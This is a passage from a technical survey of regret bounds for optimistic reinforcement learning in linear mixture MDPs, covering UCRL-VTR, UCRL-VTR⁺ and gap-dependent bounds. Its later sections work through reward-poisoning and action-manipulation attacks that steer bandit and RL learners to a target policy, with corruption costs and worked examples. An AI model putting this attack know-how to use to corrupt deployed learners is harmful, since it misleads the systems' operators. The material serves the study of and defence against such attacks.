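The third part bounds the sum of the bonuses with an argument called the elliptical potential lemma. Adding an input x to the data multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + xᵀΛ⁻¹x, so an input with a large bonus increases the determinant a lot. But the determinant starts at λᵈ and, after n inputs of length at most L, can't exceed (λ + nL²/d)ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives

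Σ min(1, xᵀΛ⁻¹x) ≤ 2d log(1 + nL²/(dλ)).

The squared lengths of n inputs sum to about d, up to a logarithmic factor, however large n is. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the lengths sum to about √(dn). For 100 swims in a row, the squared lengths sum to about 5 and the bonuses to about 19β. If Λ had never changed, these sums would have been 104 and 102β.

The last step is to multiply by β, which is about H√d. If the weights are the same at every step, a single regression receives about KH inputs, and the regret is of order H√d × √(dKH) = d√(H³K). If the weights vary by step, there are H regressions with K inputs each, and the regret is of order H × H√d × √(dK) = d√(H⁴K), which is larger by a factor of √H.

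### Beyond linear models: the eluder dimension

For general model classes, which have no matrix Λ and so no determinant, Ayoub and colleagues use the eluder dimension. Russo and Van Roy introduced it to measure how often functions in a class that nearly agree on past inputs can still differ on a new one. An input is ε-independent of earlier inputs if two functions in the class differ by more than ε on it, while the root of their summed squared differences on the earlier inputs is at most ε. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of its predecessors.

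In the river example, the functions are mixtures of the calm and flood models. Two sets of weights can give the same predictions for resting but different predictions for swimming, so a swim is independent of any number of rests. Once the data contain both a rest and a swim, sets of weights that give similar predictions for those also give similar predictions for everything else. For a mixture of d basis models, the eluder dimension is d up to logarithmic factors.

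With D for the eluder dimension at scale α, the general theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

regret ≤ α + H min(D, K(H − 1)) + 4β √(D K(H − 1)) + H √(2K(H − 1) log(1/δ)).

The second term allows for a limited number of surprises, each of which adds at most H to the regret. The third replaces the sum of bonuses, and the fourth is the mean-zero noise. The bound depends on the numbers of states and actions only through D and β.

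### The bounds in one notation

Ayoub and colleagues state their linear bound in two forms that don't match. The abstract gives d√(H³T), with T the total number of steps, while the corollary in the body gives d√(H³K). Since T = KH, the abstract's bound is larger by a factor of √H. The abstract must be using T for steps, rather than for episodes as some other papers do, because its lower bound, √(HdT), agrees with the theorem's H√(dK) only if T = KH.

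The corollary's bound follows from the proof when the weights are the same at every step, which is the case the paper treats. The abstract's bound is true but looser, and it happens to equal the bound for weights that vary by step. Zhou and colleagues explain the extra √H in a footnote. Papers on the step-varying case therefore quote the UCRL-VTR bound as d√(H³T) or, equivalently, d√(H⁴K).

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The bound for UCRL-VTR⁺ holds when d is at least H and there are enough episodes.

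| Result | Weights | In episodes K | In steps T |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-VTR | same at every step | d√(H³K) | dH√T |
| Lower bound for any learner (2020) | same at every step | H√(dK) | √(dHT) |
| UCRL-VTR | vary by step | d√(H⁴K) | d√(H³T) |
| UCRL-VTR⁺ | vary by step | d√(H³K) | dH√T |
| Lower bound for any learner (2020) | vary by step | d√(H³K) | dH√T |
| UCRL-VTR with a minimum gap | vary by step | d²H⁵/gap | d²H⁵/gap |

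The first two rows differ by a factor of √(dH). Ayoub and colleagues obtained their lower bound by rewriting a known hard problem with two states as a linear mixture, and they left open whether the upper or the lower bound is loose.

### UCRL-VTR⁺ and its matching lower bound

UCRL-VTR⁺ closes the gap for mixture weights that vary by step. It counts noisy targets less in its regression, so it needs an estimate of each target's variance. The expected square of the next value is also linear in the mixture weights, so a second ridge regression with squared targets can estimate it. In the sandbar river with values 0, 1 and 2, the calm model predicts an expected square of 2.7 and the flood model predicts 0.7. The even mixture gives 1.7, and subtracting the squared mean of 1 leaves the correct variance of 0.7. Zhou and colleagues add a margin for estimation error and never let the variance they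 use fall below H²/d.

The improvement comes from the law of total variance. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². This variance equals the expected sum of the variances of the next-state values over the episode, so the H variances average at most H, although a single one could be about H². The typical noise is therefore √H instead of H, which removes a factor of √H from the regret.

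The full upper bound is √(d²H² + dH³) √T + d²H³ + d³H², up to logarithmic factors. It reduces to dH√T when d ≥ H and T ≥ d⁴H² + d³H³. For d = H = 10, the second condition requires at least two million steps, or 200,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

To prove the lower bound, Zhou and colleagues construct an environment in which no learner can do better. The learner moves along a chain of states. At each step it picks one of 2ᵈ⁻¹ actions, and with probability close to 1/H it moves to a goal state that gives a reward of 1 on every remaining step. The best action raises this probability very slightly, and it depends on d − 1 unknown signs that differ from step to step. The chance of not having reached the goal halfway through is about 0.6, so the learner faces roughly H/2 separate bandit problems, each with a possible reward of order H. The regrets from these problems add up to at least dH√T.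 A small change to the features makes the environment a linear MDP, so the bound also applies to linear MDPs.

### Logarithmic regret when there is a gap

Square-root bounds describe the worst environment for a given number of episodes, where the best action is barely better than the others. He et al. study environments where the best action is clearly better. The gap of an action is the optimal value of the state minus the optimal Q of that action, and "gap" in the table means the smallest nonzero gap. In the two-bank river it is 0.2, the loss from swimming instead of resting on the near bank at the last step.

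The expected regret equals the expected sum of the gaps of all the actions taken. He and colleagues therefore sort mistakes into bands by size, each band covering a factor of two, and count how many mistakes a band can contain. Suppose that at some step the learner falls short of the optimal value by at least ε in N episodes. Optimism means that its estimates in those episodes were too high by at least ε each, or Nε in total. But the bonuses limit the total overestimate in any N episodes to about dH²√N. So N is at most about d²H⁴/ε². (The same count is useful to an attacker, because it limits how often the learner departs from whatever policy looks best.)

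A band of mistakes of size ε then contributes at most d²H⁴/ε to the regret. The band with the smallest mistakes dominates, and summing over H steps gives d²H⁵/gap, multiplied by log³T and some smaller logarithms. The corresponding bound for LSVI-UCB in linear MDPs is d³H⁵/gap. The explicit constant for UCRL-VTR is 4,097, so the theorem is a better guide to how the regret grows than to its size in a realistic run. He et al. also prove that no algorithm can improve on dH/gap in general.

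Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) narrow this range for linear MDPs in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They prove a regret bound of d²H³/gap + d⁶H⁵ for LSVI-UCB⁺⁺, a variance-weighted successor of LSVI-UCB, and show that d²H³/gap is unavoidable for a broad class of algorithms whose ellipsoidal bonus stays active throughout learning. For arbitrary algorithms, their lower bound is dH³ log K/gap. Exploring with an ellipsoidal bonus may therefore increase regret by a factor of up to d over the best possible method, though no known method avoids this. Zhang and colleagues note that UCRL-VTR⁺ still lacks such an analysis.

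### Optimal rates without a bonus

A learner can also reach the optimal square-root rate without optimism, by using posterior sampling. It starts from a prior distribution over models. In each episode it draws one model at random from the posterior, given the data so far, and follows the best policy for that model. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves a regret bound of order d√(H³K) for this method in linear mixture MDPs with known rewards, the same order as for UCRL-VTR⁺. The best previous bound for posterior sampling was d√(H⁴K), and it required the weights at different steps to be independent under the prior.

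Goo and Hong's proof uses posterior sampling in place of optimism. Given the data, the sampled model and the true model have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. This argument bounds only the regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior, whereas the bounds for UCRL-VTR hold in every environment in the class. The proof also assumes exact sampling from the posterior, which can be hard.

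General bounds for linear mixtures are far from tight in small tabular problems. In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider S states, A actions, the same dynamics at every step and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. Their algorithm has regret of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, which does not depend on H, even logarithmically. With five states and two actions, √(SA) is about 3, while the dimension d = S²A that multiplies √K in the bound for UCRL-VTR is 50. However, the first term of the new bound exceeds the second in this example only after about a trillion episodes.

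### RiverSwim and WideTree

The regret bounds only limit the worst case, so they don't show whether value targets or optimism matter in practice. Ayoub and colleagues tested the two separately. Their learners fitted a model either to values or to next states, and explored either by optimism or by ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action that looks best. The ε-greedy learners used the best ε for each environment, which gave them an unfair advantage. The results are averages over 10 runs for the optimistic learners and 30 for the ε-greedy ones.

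RiverSwim is a chain of states with a small reward at the left end, where every episode starts, and a large one at the right end. Swimming left always moves the swimmer left, while swimming right usually leaves them in place, sometimes moves them right and occasionally moves them left. Ayoub and colleagues used chains of 3, 4 and 5 states, with episodes four times as long as the chain. The best policy collects a total reward of about 5.7 per episode for each chain length.

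ε-greedy does badly here because reaching the right end takes several swims against the current. With ε = 0.01, the value that worked best, a learner that currently prefers left swims right with probability 0.005 per step. Two such swims in a row have a probability of 0.000025.

UCRL-VTR learned fastest. For the other methods, 100,000 episodes were barely enough to find a good policy. Value targets beat next-state counts only when combined with optimism, and did worse than counts with ε-greedy exploration. This is probably because a learner's values are uninformative until it finds the large reward, and without a bonus it has little reason to keep looking.

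Ayoub and colleagues also measured how far each learned model was from the true transition probabilities, ignoring actions that the learner had abandoned. UCRL-VTR learned an accurate model in RiverSwim, but they call this an accidental feature of the environment. The optimistic learner that combined both kinds of target almost always used the bonus from value targets, which shrank much faster.

WideTree is designed to distinguish making good decisions from learning a good model. In each two-step episode, the first action leads to one of two middle states, and the second leads from there to one of several final states. Every route through one middle state earns 1 and every route through the other earns 0, so only the first action affects the reward.

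Both learners with value targets ended up with equally poor models. UCRL-VTR still found the right first action quickly and had low regret, but its ε-greedy counterpart kept losing reward to random actions. With ε = 0.1 and two first actions, that loss averages 0.05 per episode and never shrinks. The optimistic learner that counted next states was even slower because it kept exploring the second step.

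The bonus formula explains the difference. The episode ends after the second step, so every next state has value zero, which makes x = 0 and UCRL-VTR's bonus zero. The counting learner's bonus depends on how often it has tried each action in each state, whether or not the outcome affects any reward.

In both environments the learner knows the rewards, so the results give no evidence about learning from rewards that the learner has to estimate.

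### What the guarantee assumes

The true transition model has to belong to the learner's class. For a linear mixture, this means the d basis models must be correct. Ayoub and colleagues say that a larger confidence set can accommodate a model slightly outside the class, but leave the details for future work. To compute β, the learner also needs bounds on the lengths of θ⋆ and the inputs.

The transition probabilities must stay the same across episodes because the regression pools all past data. The value function must be fixed before the environment draws the next state. The logarithmic bound also requires the smallest gap to be greater than zero, which can fail when there are infinitely many states.

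The theorems for UCRL-VTR and UCRL-VTR⁺ assume known rewards, and the proof uses this assumption twice. First, the learner adds the true reward to its optimistic prediction, which keeps Q above the optimal value. Second, the reward cancels in the difference between the learner's estimate and the true value of its policy.

A learner that estimates the rewards with a second regression can add a second bonus for the uncertainty in that estimate. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of these bonuses in the same way. But the second regression needs its own confidence ellipsoid, which is valid only if the errors in the observed rewards average to zero, as they do for uncorrupted rewards with random noise.

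## What a false reward changes inside the learner

Ayoub and colleagues extend their results to unknown rewards in a footnote, but give no details. The version below is a natural way to fill them in. Claims about it without a named source are derived from their proof and are not published theorems.

### UCRL-VTR with estimated rewards

Suppose the reward is linear in known features, r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · ρ⋆, where the features have length at most 1 and the learner doesn't know the d weights ρ⋆. (There could be more or fewer reward weights than transition weights, but using d for both keeps the formulas short.) At each step the learner receives a report r̂, which may be false. After each episode it picks the ρ̂ that minimises

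Σ (φ · ρ − r̂)² + λ‖ρ‖², summing over all past steps.

The matrix G = λI + Σ φφᵀ plays the same part for rewards as Λ does for transitions. The optimistic values become

Qₕ(s, a) = φ · ρ̂ + βᵣ √(φᵀG⁻¹φ) + x · θ̂ + β √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), clipped to lie between 0 and H.

The first two terms are the estimated reward and its bonus, and the last two are the predicted next value and its bonus. The clipping at zero is new. Without it, false reports could make values negative by pushing an estimated reward below zero. The transition regression uses these values as targets, and its confidence radius requires them to lie between 0 and H.

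The learner fits rewards and transitions in separate regressions, so a false reward does not directly corrupt its transition model. In the mixture model of *Bilinear Classes*, rewards and transitions share the same weights, so a learner could use less data by fitting both at once, with r̂ + V(s′) as the target. But a false reward would then corrupt the transition model directly, much as it corrupts the single regression of LSVI-UCB.

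### One false report, step by step

In the two-bank river, each combination of bank and action has its own reward feature, and λ = 1. The swimmer has rested on the far bank three times and received the true reward of 1 each time. The fourth time, the attacker reports a reward of 0.2.

1. The estimated reward for resting on the far bank becomes (3 + 0.2)/5 = 0.64. With an honest report it would have been 4/5 = 0.8.
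2. The reward bonus becomes βᵣ/√5, exactly as it would have with an honest report.
3. In the next episode, the learner's value for the far bank is 0.16 lower than it would have been.
4. The input x for swimming changes too. The calm model's prediction falls by 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144 and the flood model's by 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048.
5. If the learner's mixture weights are right, its predicted value for swimming from the near bank falls by 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096.

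A change of 0.8 in one report lowers the value of swimming by about 0.1, ignoring the clipping and a small change in the transition bonus. If the attacker repeats the false report on every visit, the estimated reward drifts towards 0.2.

### Why the transition set stays valid

The false report has changed both the inputs and the targets of the transition regression. The regression remains valid because it needs a value function V fixed before the environment draws s′, and the attacker can influence V only through reports from earlier episodes. Even an attacker who saw s′ before falsifying the reward for that step could not change the V used there, because the learner doesn't update V until the episode is over.

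In their proof, Ayoub and colleagues condition the noise on a history that includes the value functions, so it doesn't matter how the learner computed them. With an attacker, the history must also include the false rewards and any random numbers used to generate them. The environment uses neither when it draws the next state, so the noise still averages to zero.

Zhou and colleagues point out that V(s′) and x can be read as the reward and the context of a linear bandit. In this inner bandit the learner computes the reward itself from the state it sees. The attacker can influence which question the regression asks, but can't tamper with the answer. (An attacker who could misreport the next state would break this.)

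For a linear mixture, the radius β doesn't change either, because it depends on the range of the targets, which the clipping preserves. For the general version of UCRL-VTR, Ayoub and colleagues measure the richness of the model class using only value functions that are optimal for some model in the class under the true reward, but false rewards can produce others. Their calculation for linear mixtures assumes only that H bounds the value functions, so it covers these others too. For other model classes, the covering number and the eluder dimension would have to allow for a larger set of value functions.

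The elliptical potential lemma also still holds, because it is purely algebraic and applies to any sequence of inputs. The sum of the transition bonuses therefore has the same bound with or without an attack.

### Different values, different dynamics

Even valid observations are uninformative when the learner values every place equally. An attacker can cause this with repeated false reports that lower the learner's value for the far bank to 0.2, the same as for the near bank. A swim then has the same input as a rest, x = (0.2, 0.2), so the learner learns nothing about the current from it.

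The learner also has less reason to find out about the current. Suppose it collected data from 10 swims and 90 rests while its values were still right, with λ = 1. The transition bonus for another swim would be 0.26β if it still valued the far bank at 1, but it is 0.08β at a value of 0.2. The bonus is smaller because the current seems to matter less, even though the learner has learned nothing more about it.

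In WideTree, the learner benefited from ignoring irrelevant dynamics. Under attack, the false rewards determine which dynamics the learner treats as relevant, and can add ones that are actually irrelevant. For example, if the sandbar and the far bank are really worth the same, false rewards that make one look better bring the split between them back into the regression, and the transition bonus then encourages the learner to study that split.

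If the attacker stops and the values recover, the old observations remain valid, but swims recorded with x = (0.2, 0.2) still carry no information about the current, so the learner has to swim again to learn about it.

### The bias that the bonus doesn't cover

The reward regression has no such protection, because its targets are the reports themselves. Write each report as

r̂ᵢ = φᵢ · ρ⋆ + ηᵢ + cᵢ,

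where ηᵢ is random noise and cᵢ is the attacker's change. The changes add up to at most C in absolute size. The error of the ridge estimate then splits into three parts:

ρ̂ − ρ⋆ = G⁻¹ Σ ηᵢφᵢ − λG⁻¹ρ⋆ + G⁻¹ Σ cᵢφᵢ.

The usual radius βᵣ covers the noise and the shrinkage towards zero. The third part is new. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, show how earlier work bounds it for linear bandits. In the units of the ellipsoid, its length is at most

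Σ |cᵢ| √(φᵢᵀG⁻¹φᵢ) ≤ C/√λ,

because no feature vector of length 1 or less can measure more than 1/√λ in these units. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the bias in the predicted reward for features φ is therefore at most (C/√λ) √(φᵀG⁻¹φ). With λ = 1, this is C times the length of φ as measured by G⁻¹.

The bonus is βᵣ times the same length. It depends only on the inputs, not on the reported rewards, so a hundred false reports shrink it exactly as much as a hundred true ones. Suppose the attacker lowers every report for some action by c. After n trials, with a separate feature for that action and λ = 1, the bias is cn/(n + 1), which approaches c, while the bonus βᵣ/√(n + 1) goes to zero. So whatever the value of βᵣ, the true reward eventually lies outside the learner's confidence set, and the learner is no longer optimistic about that action.

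### Eighteen false reports

The smallest example has one state, two actions and one step per episode. There are no next values to predict, so the learner only has to estimate rewards by regression. Each action has its own feature, λ = 1, and the rewards have no noise. The better action gives a reward of 0.8 and the worse one 0.6. The radius formula gives βᵣ = √λ‖ρ⋆‖ = 1, because ρ⋆ = (0.8, 0.6) has length 1. After n trials of an action, its bonus is therefore 1/√(n + 1).

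The attacker reports 0.4 whenever the learner tries the better action and leaves the other reports alone. After n trials, the learner's optimistic estimate for the better action is

0.4n/(n + 1) + 1/√(n + 1).

The estimate for the better action is 0.8 after three trials and 0.767 after four, so from then on it is below the true reward. The estimate for the worse action always stays above 0.6, and above 0.609 within the first 10,000 rounds. After 17 trials, the estimate for the better action is 0.613, which is still high enough for the learner to try it again. After 18, it is 0.608, and the learner doesn't try the action again within the 10,000 rounds.

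| Rounds | Trials of the better action | Corruption C | Regret under attack | Regret without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 3.2 | 18.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 6.0 | 197 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 7.2 | 1,996 | 3.2 |

A corruption of 7.2 raises the regret from 3.2 to almost 2,000. But the learner performs very well on the reported rewards. It makes only 18 apparent mistakes, each adding 0.2 to its apparent regret, for a total of 3.6.

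Most of the false reports come early. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* warns that corruption in the first episodes does lasting damage because standard algorithms rely on those episodes for exploration. The example shows the same effect. The eighteenth trial happens at about round 5,400. If the attacker leaves then, the learner doesn't return to the better action until about round 14,200, when its regret has passed 2,800. It then receives an uncorrupted reward of 0.8, which raises its estimate enough for another trial, and it recovers.

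If the attacker continues, the learner tries the better action only twice more. After 20 trials, that action's optimistic estimate is 0.599, and the worse action's estimate always stays above that. A total corruption of C = 8 therefore makes regret grow linearly forever. No regret bound for this learner can depend on the corruption only through C and still grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

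### The price of a wider radius

A learner that knows an upper bound C on the corruption can repair its confidence set by using βᵣ + C/√λ as the radius. The true reward weights then lie in the ellipsoid again with high probability, and the proof for UCRL-VTR goes through with one extra term. With λ = 1,

regret of the episode ≤ Σ 2β √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) + Σ 2(βᵣ + C) √(φᵀG⁻¹φ) + Σ ξₕ, summing over the steps.

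A false reward does not change the transition radius β. By the elliptical potential lemma, the lengths √(φᵀG⁻¹φ) of n inputs sum to about √(dn), up to logarithmic factors. With one step per episode, n = K, so the corruption adds regret of order C√(dK).

For longer episodes, the extra regret depends on how the learner organises its reward regressions. If the reward weights vary by step, the learner fits H regressions with K inputs each. Let Cₕ be the corruption at step h, and C the total over all steps. When the learner knows a bound for every step, the extra regret is Σ Cₕ√(dK) = C√(dK). When it knows only the total, it has to widen every radius by C, and the extra regret is HC√(dK). If all steps share a single regression, the extra regret is C√(dKH).

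Published regret bounds have the same form. He and colleagues, in their paper on corrupted bandits, give the extra term as C√K, leaving out the dimension, and object that it is C times worse than the regret without corruption. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* adapts LSVI-UCB to a known bound c̄ on the number of corrupted episodes and obtains regret of order √(dT)(d + c̄), times a power of H.

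In the two-action example, the learner would use the bonus 8.2/√(n + 1). Against the same 18 false reports, its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 165, compared with 1,996 for the narrow bonus. When nobody attacks, the figures are about 164 and 3.2. The learner gets this protection by trying the worse action about 800 times, whether or not anyone attacks. The formula C√(dK) gives 1,018 here, so it overestimates the regret even for a learner that follows it.

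The factor √K comes from replacing √(φᵢᵀG⁻¹φᵢ) by 1/√λ, not from corruption alone. This replacement bounds the effect of each false report as if the learner had never tried that input. When every action has its own feature, the bias after n trials is at most C/(n + 1), not C/√(n + 1). A learner could therefore use the bonus 1/√(n + 1) + C/(n + 1). The second term sums to about C log K for each action, so corruption adds at most about dC log K to the regret. In the example, this learner's regret is about 14, with or without the attack.

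Published results for the tabular case agree with this calculation. An extra regret of dC stays below the usual √(dT) as long as C is below √(T/d). In the tabular case, d = SA, the number of state-action pairs. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* describes a simple adaptation of UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm for finite MDPs, that keeps the best known rate without corruption for C up to √(T/(SA)). With general features, a new bonus alone is not enough for an additive dependence on C, and the learners that achieve it change how they weight or select their data.

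### Attacks on optimistic bandits

The two-action attack is a small case of a known one. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, gave the first attacks on two standard bandit algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, by an attacker who doesn't know the mean rewards. UCB (upper confidence bound) is the basic optimistic bandit algorithm. It picks the action with the highest value of

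average reward + 3σ √(log t / N),

where t is the round, N counts the trials of the action and σ is the scale of the noise. With one step per episode, T is both the number of rounds and the number of episodes.

Jun and colleagues start from an "oracle attack", in which the attacker knows every action's mean reward. Whenever the learner picks an action other than the target, the attacker lowers that action's reward so that its mean is slightly below the target's. The target then looks like the best action, so a learner with logarithmic regret tries the others only about log T times, and the attacker's changes to the rewards add up to about log T. In the two-action example, the attacker likewise makes the better action look 0.2 worse than the target, and the learner stops choosing it once the bonus no longer makes up the difference.

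An attacker who doesn't know the means can use the averages seen so far. After each trial of a non-target action, Jun and colleagues' attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep the action's reported average below the target's by a margin Δ₀, plus an allowance for estimation error. The learner tries the action again only if 3σ√(log t / N) exceeds the margin. With high probability, it therefore tries each non-target action at most 2 + 9(σ/Δ₀)² log T times. For Δ₀ = 3σ and ten million rounds, the limit is 18.

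Jun and colleagues also simulated two actions with normally distributed rewards for ten million rounds. Under attack, UCB chose the attacker's target, the worse of the two actions, in all but two rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack.

Jun and colleagues note that raising the target's reward instead would require a much larger total change, because a successful attacker would have to alter the reward in almost every round. In the two-action example, reporting 1.0 for the worse action adds 0.4 per round, or nearly 4,000 over 10,000 rounds, compared with a total change of 7.2 for lowering the better action's reward.

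Larger lies are cheaper in total. If the attacker reports 0 instead of 0.4 for the better action, its optimistic estimate after two trials is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, and the learner never tries it again. Two false reports with a total corruption of 1.6 do more damage than the earlier 18. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, explains why. If the learner tries an action c times and the action is better than the target by Δ, the attack costs about

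cΔ + 3σ √(c log T),

which is smallest when c is small. Zuo's attack therefore pushes the average down by an exponentially growing margin with each trial. The learner then makes only about log log T such trials, and the total cost grows like √(log T). Zuo also proves a lower bound for UCB that matches this up to log log T factors.

Zuo proves that the total corruption needed to attack ε-greedy must grow at least like Δ log T when the exploration rate falls as 1/t, because the learner keeps trying the better action at random and the attacker has to corrupt the reward every time. Zuo suggests that UCB may be the easiest of the popular algorithms to exploit. Optimism makes the learner stop trying an action that looks bad, and the attacker controls which actions look bad. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) steer UCB without false rewards by changing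 which action the environment receives, with total manipulation that grows logarithmically.

The √(log T) attack works only if the attacker can change rewards by large amounts. With σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, 3σ√(log T) is about 1.2, which is more than the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. If reported rewards must stay in this range, the attacker can't make any action look worse than 0, and the corruption needed depends on how far the target action's reward is above 0. Suppose the worse action in the example had a reward of 0.02 instead of 0.6. Even if the attacker reports 0 for the better action every time, the learner tries it about 1,070 times in 10,000 rounds, and the total corruption is about 855.

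*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect for an attacker who acts only before deployment. The attacker inserts fake records, with rewards in the valid range, into the log of past actions and rewards that the learner starts from. The paper measures the attack by the number of fake records. Everything the learner sees after deployment is genuine, but with high probability UCB still chooses the target in every round.

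With A actions and T rounds, the attack needs about A log T records when the target is well above the floor, and no successful attack can use fewer by more than a constant factor. Very close to the floor, the minimum rises to the order of T^(2/3) (A log T)^(1/3) records. For ten actions and a million rounds, these are about 140 and 52,000 records, ignoring constants.

Near the floor, lowering the competitors is also no longer enough. Zeng and colleagues prove that a minimum-cost attack must use a substantial share of its records to raise the target, about two thirds in their construction. Genuine rewards gradually dilute the effect of these records, so the cost grows with a power of T. Jun and colleagues' argument against raising the target still holds for an attacker who incurs a cost in every round, but fake records inserted in advance incur a cost only once.

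All these attacks on UCB assume that the attacker can change the apparent reward of one action without affecting the others. This holds in the two-action example because each action has its own features. When actions share features, false rewards for one action also change the estimates for others, possibly including the target. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that whether an attack can succeed with little corruption then depends on the geometry of the features and, when episodes have more than one step, on which states the target policy reaches.

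## When an attacker who knows the environment can choose the learner's policy

The attacks on UCB exploit its bonus formula. An attacker who knows the environment does not need such details of the algorithm, because a regret guarantee alone limits how often a learner departs from the policy that looks best.

### From regret to departures

Suppose the attacker picks a second set of rewards and reports those, with suitable noise, instead of the true ones. The learner's data then look exactly like data from an uncorrupted environment with those rewards. The learner's regret guarantee holds in that environment too, so its regret R, measured on the reported rewards, grows more slowly than the number of episodes K.

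Suppose that the target policy is best under the reported rewards, and that in every state it visits, any other action is worse by at least a margin ε. Regret is the expected sum of the gaps of the actions taken. The learner's first departure from the target policy in an episode happens in a state that the policy visits, so it adds at least ε to this sum. Later actions can't reduce the sum because no gap is negative, so on average the learner departs from the target policy in at most R/ε episodes.

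If the second set of rewards matches the true rewards wherever the learner follows the target policy, the attacker changes rewards only in episodes where the learner departs from that policy. They change at most H rewards in each of these episodes, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the average total corruption is at most HR/ε.

In the earlier two-action example, the apparent regret of 3.6 divided by the margin of 0.2 equals the 18 departures exactly. The margin is also 0.2 in the river attack where the attacker reports a reward of 0.2 for resting on the far bank.

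An attacker needs less corruption when the learner has a better regret guarantee. If UCRL-VTR keeps its regret of order d√(H³K) when it estimates the rewards, the corruption is at most of order d√(H⁵K)/ε. If its logarithmic bound also holds in that case, and the attacker gives the reported rewards a clear gap everywhere, the corruption grows only as a power of log K.

The attacker needs a second set of rewards with a positive margin. Whether one exists depends on how far the attacker can change each reward, which states the actions lead to, and which features the actions share.

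### Limits on the size of each change

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and moves each entry a little towards the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Rewards are discounted, so a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1.

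A change of Δ at every step adds up to Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that the table eventually stays within this distance of the true Q-values, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) by raising one entry and lowering another. If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap in any state, the learner still finds the best policy. If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the largest gap the attacker has to overturn, the attacker can't impose the target policy, though the learner may not settle on the best policy either.

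An attack exists whenever Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap it must overturn. If that gap is 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the attack is impossible when Δ is below 0.01 and possible when Δ is above 0.19, but the theorems don't cover the values in between. With the same gap and γ = 0, both thresholds are 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues count the rounds in which the learner's table disagrees with the target, not the total change to the rewards. Their attack lowers the other actions' rewards and also raises those of the target actions, so the attacker keeps changing rewards after the table matches the target. In the two-action example, their attack would indefinitely report just over 0.7 for the worse action and just under 0.7 for the better one. Over 10,000 rounds, the changes would total about 1,000, compared with 7.2 for an attack that doesn't change the target action's rewards. But that second attack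 works only if the attacker can change a reward by more than 0.2, twice the threshold.

The attack can also be slow. It makes the same change every time the learner takes a given action in a given state, and Q-learning with random exploration may need exponentially many steps in the number of states to adopt the target policy. Zhang and colleagues give a faster attack that monitors the learner's Q-table and works on one state at a time. It needs only polynomially many steps if the attacker cares about few states and can make larger changes.

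### Actions that lead to good states

An attacker can fail even when it can report any reward between 0 and 1. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states and two steps. Staying put earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving to the other state earns 1. The target policy always stays, and the attacker can falsify only the rewards for moving.

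From the first state, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A learner that moves and then stays earns the reported reward for moving plus 0.6. The attacker can't report less than 0 for moving, so the target policy always looks worse than moving and then staying, by at least 0.1.

The river behaves the same way if some episodes start on the far bank. In those episodes, the target policy of always resting rests on the far bank, so the attacker has to leave the reward there at 1. From the near bank, resting is worth 0.4 and swimming is worth 0.68. The reward for swimming is already 0, so the attacker can't lower it.

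The attacker can overcome this obstacle by reporting negative rewards. If the attacker reports −0.48 for swimming at the first step, the value of swimming drops to 0.2, which is 0.2 less than the value of resting. Rangi and colleagues prove that with unbounded reports, an attacker can steer any learner with regret of order √K to any target policy in a finite MDP, with total corruption of the same order. The attacker doesn't need to know where the actions lead, because they can report a reward for each non-target action so low that it is worse than the target action even if the best possible future follows it and the worst possible future follows the target action.

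An attacker who must keep rewards between 0 and 1 can also succeed by changing the action that the environment carries out. In a second attack by Rangi and colleagues, whenever the learner chooses an action other than the target, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The learner's choice then leads to the same state as the target action but appears to earn less immediate reward. The attack needs about √K action changes and about √K reward changes.

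### Actions that share features

Even with a single state and a single step, an attack can be impossible if the actions share features. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives the exact condition under which a linear bandit can be attacked. In an example with three actions, two have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reward weights are θ = (0.9, 0.3), so their rewards are 0.9 and 0.3. The attacker wants the learner to choose the third action.

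Suppose the third action has features (0.6, 0.6) and therefore a reward of 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.72. The attacker looks for false weights θ† that leave this reward unchanged, so the two weights must also sum to 1.2. These weights are the reported rewards of the other two actions. The larger of two numbers that sum to 1.2 is at least 0.6, so the best choice is θ† = (0.6, 0.6). The target's reward then exceeds each of the other two by 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12.

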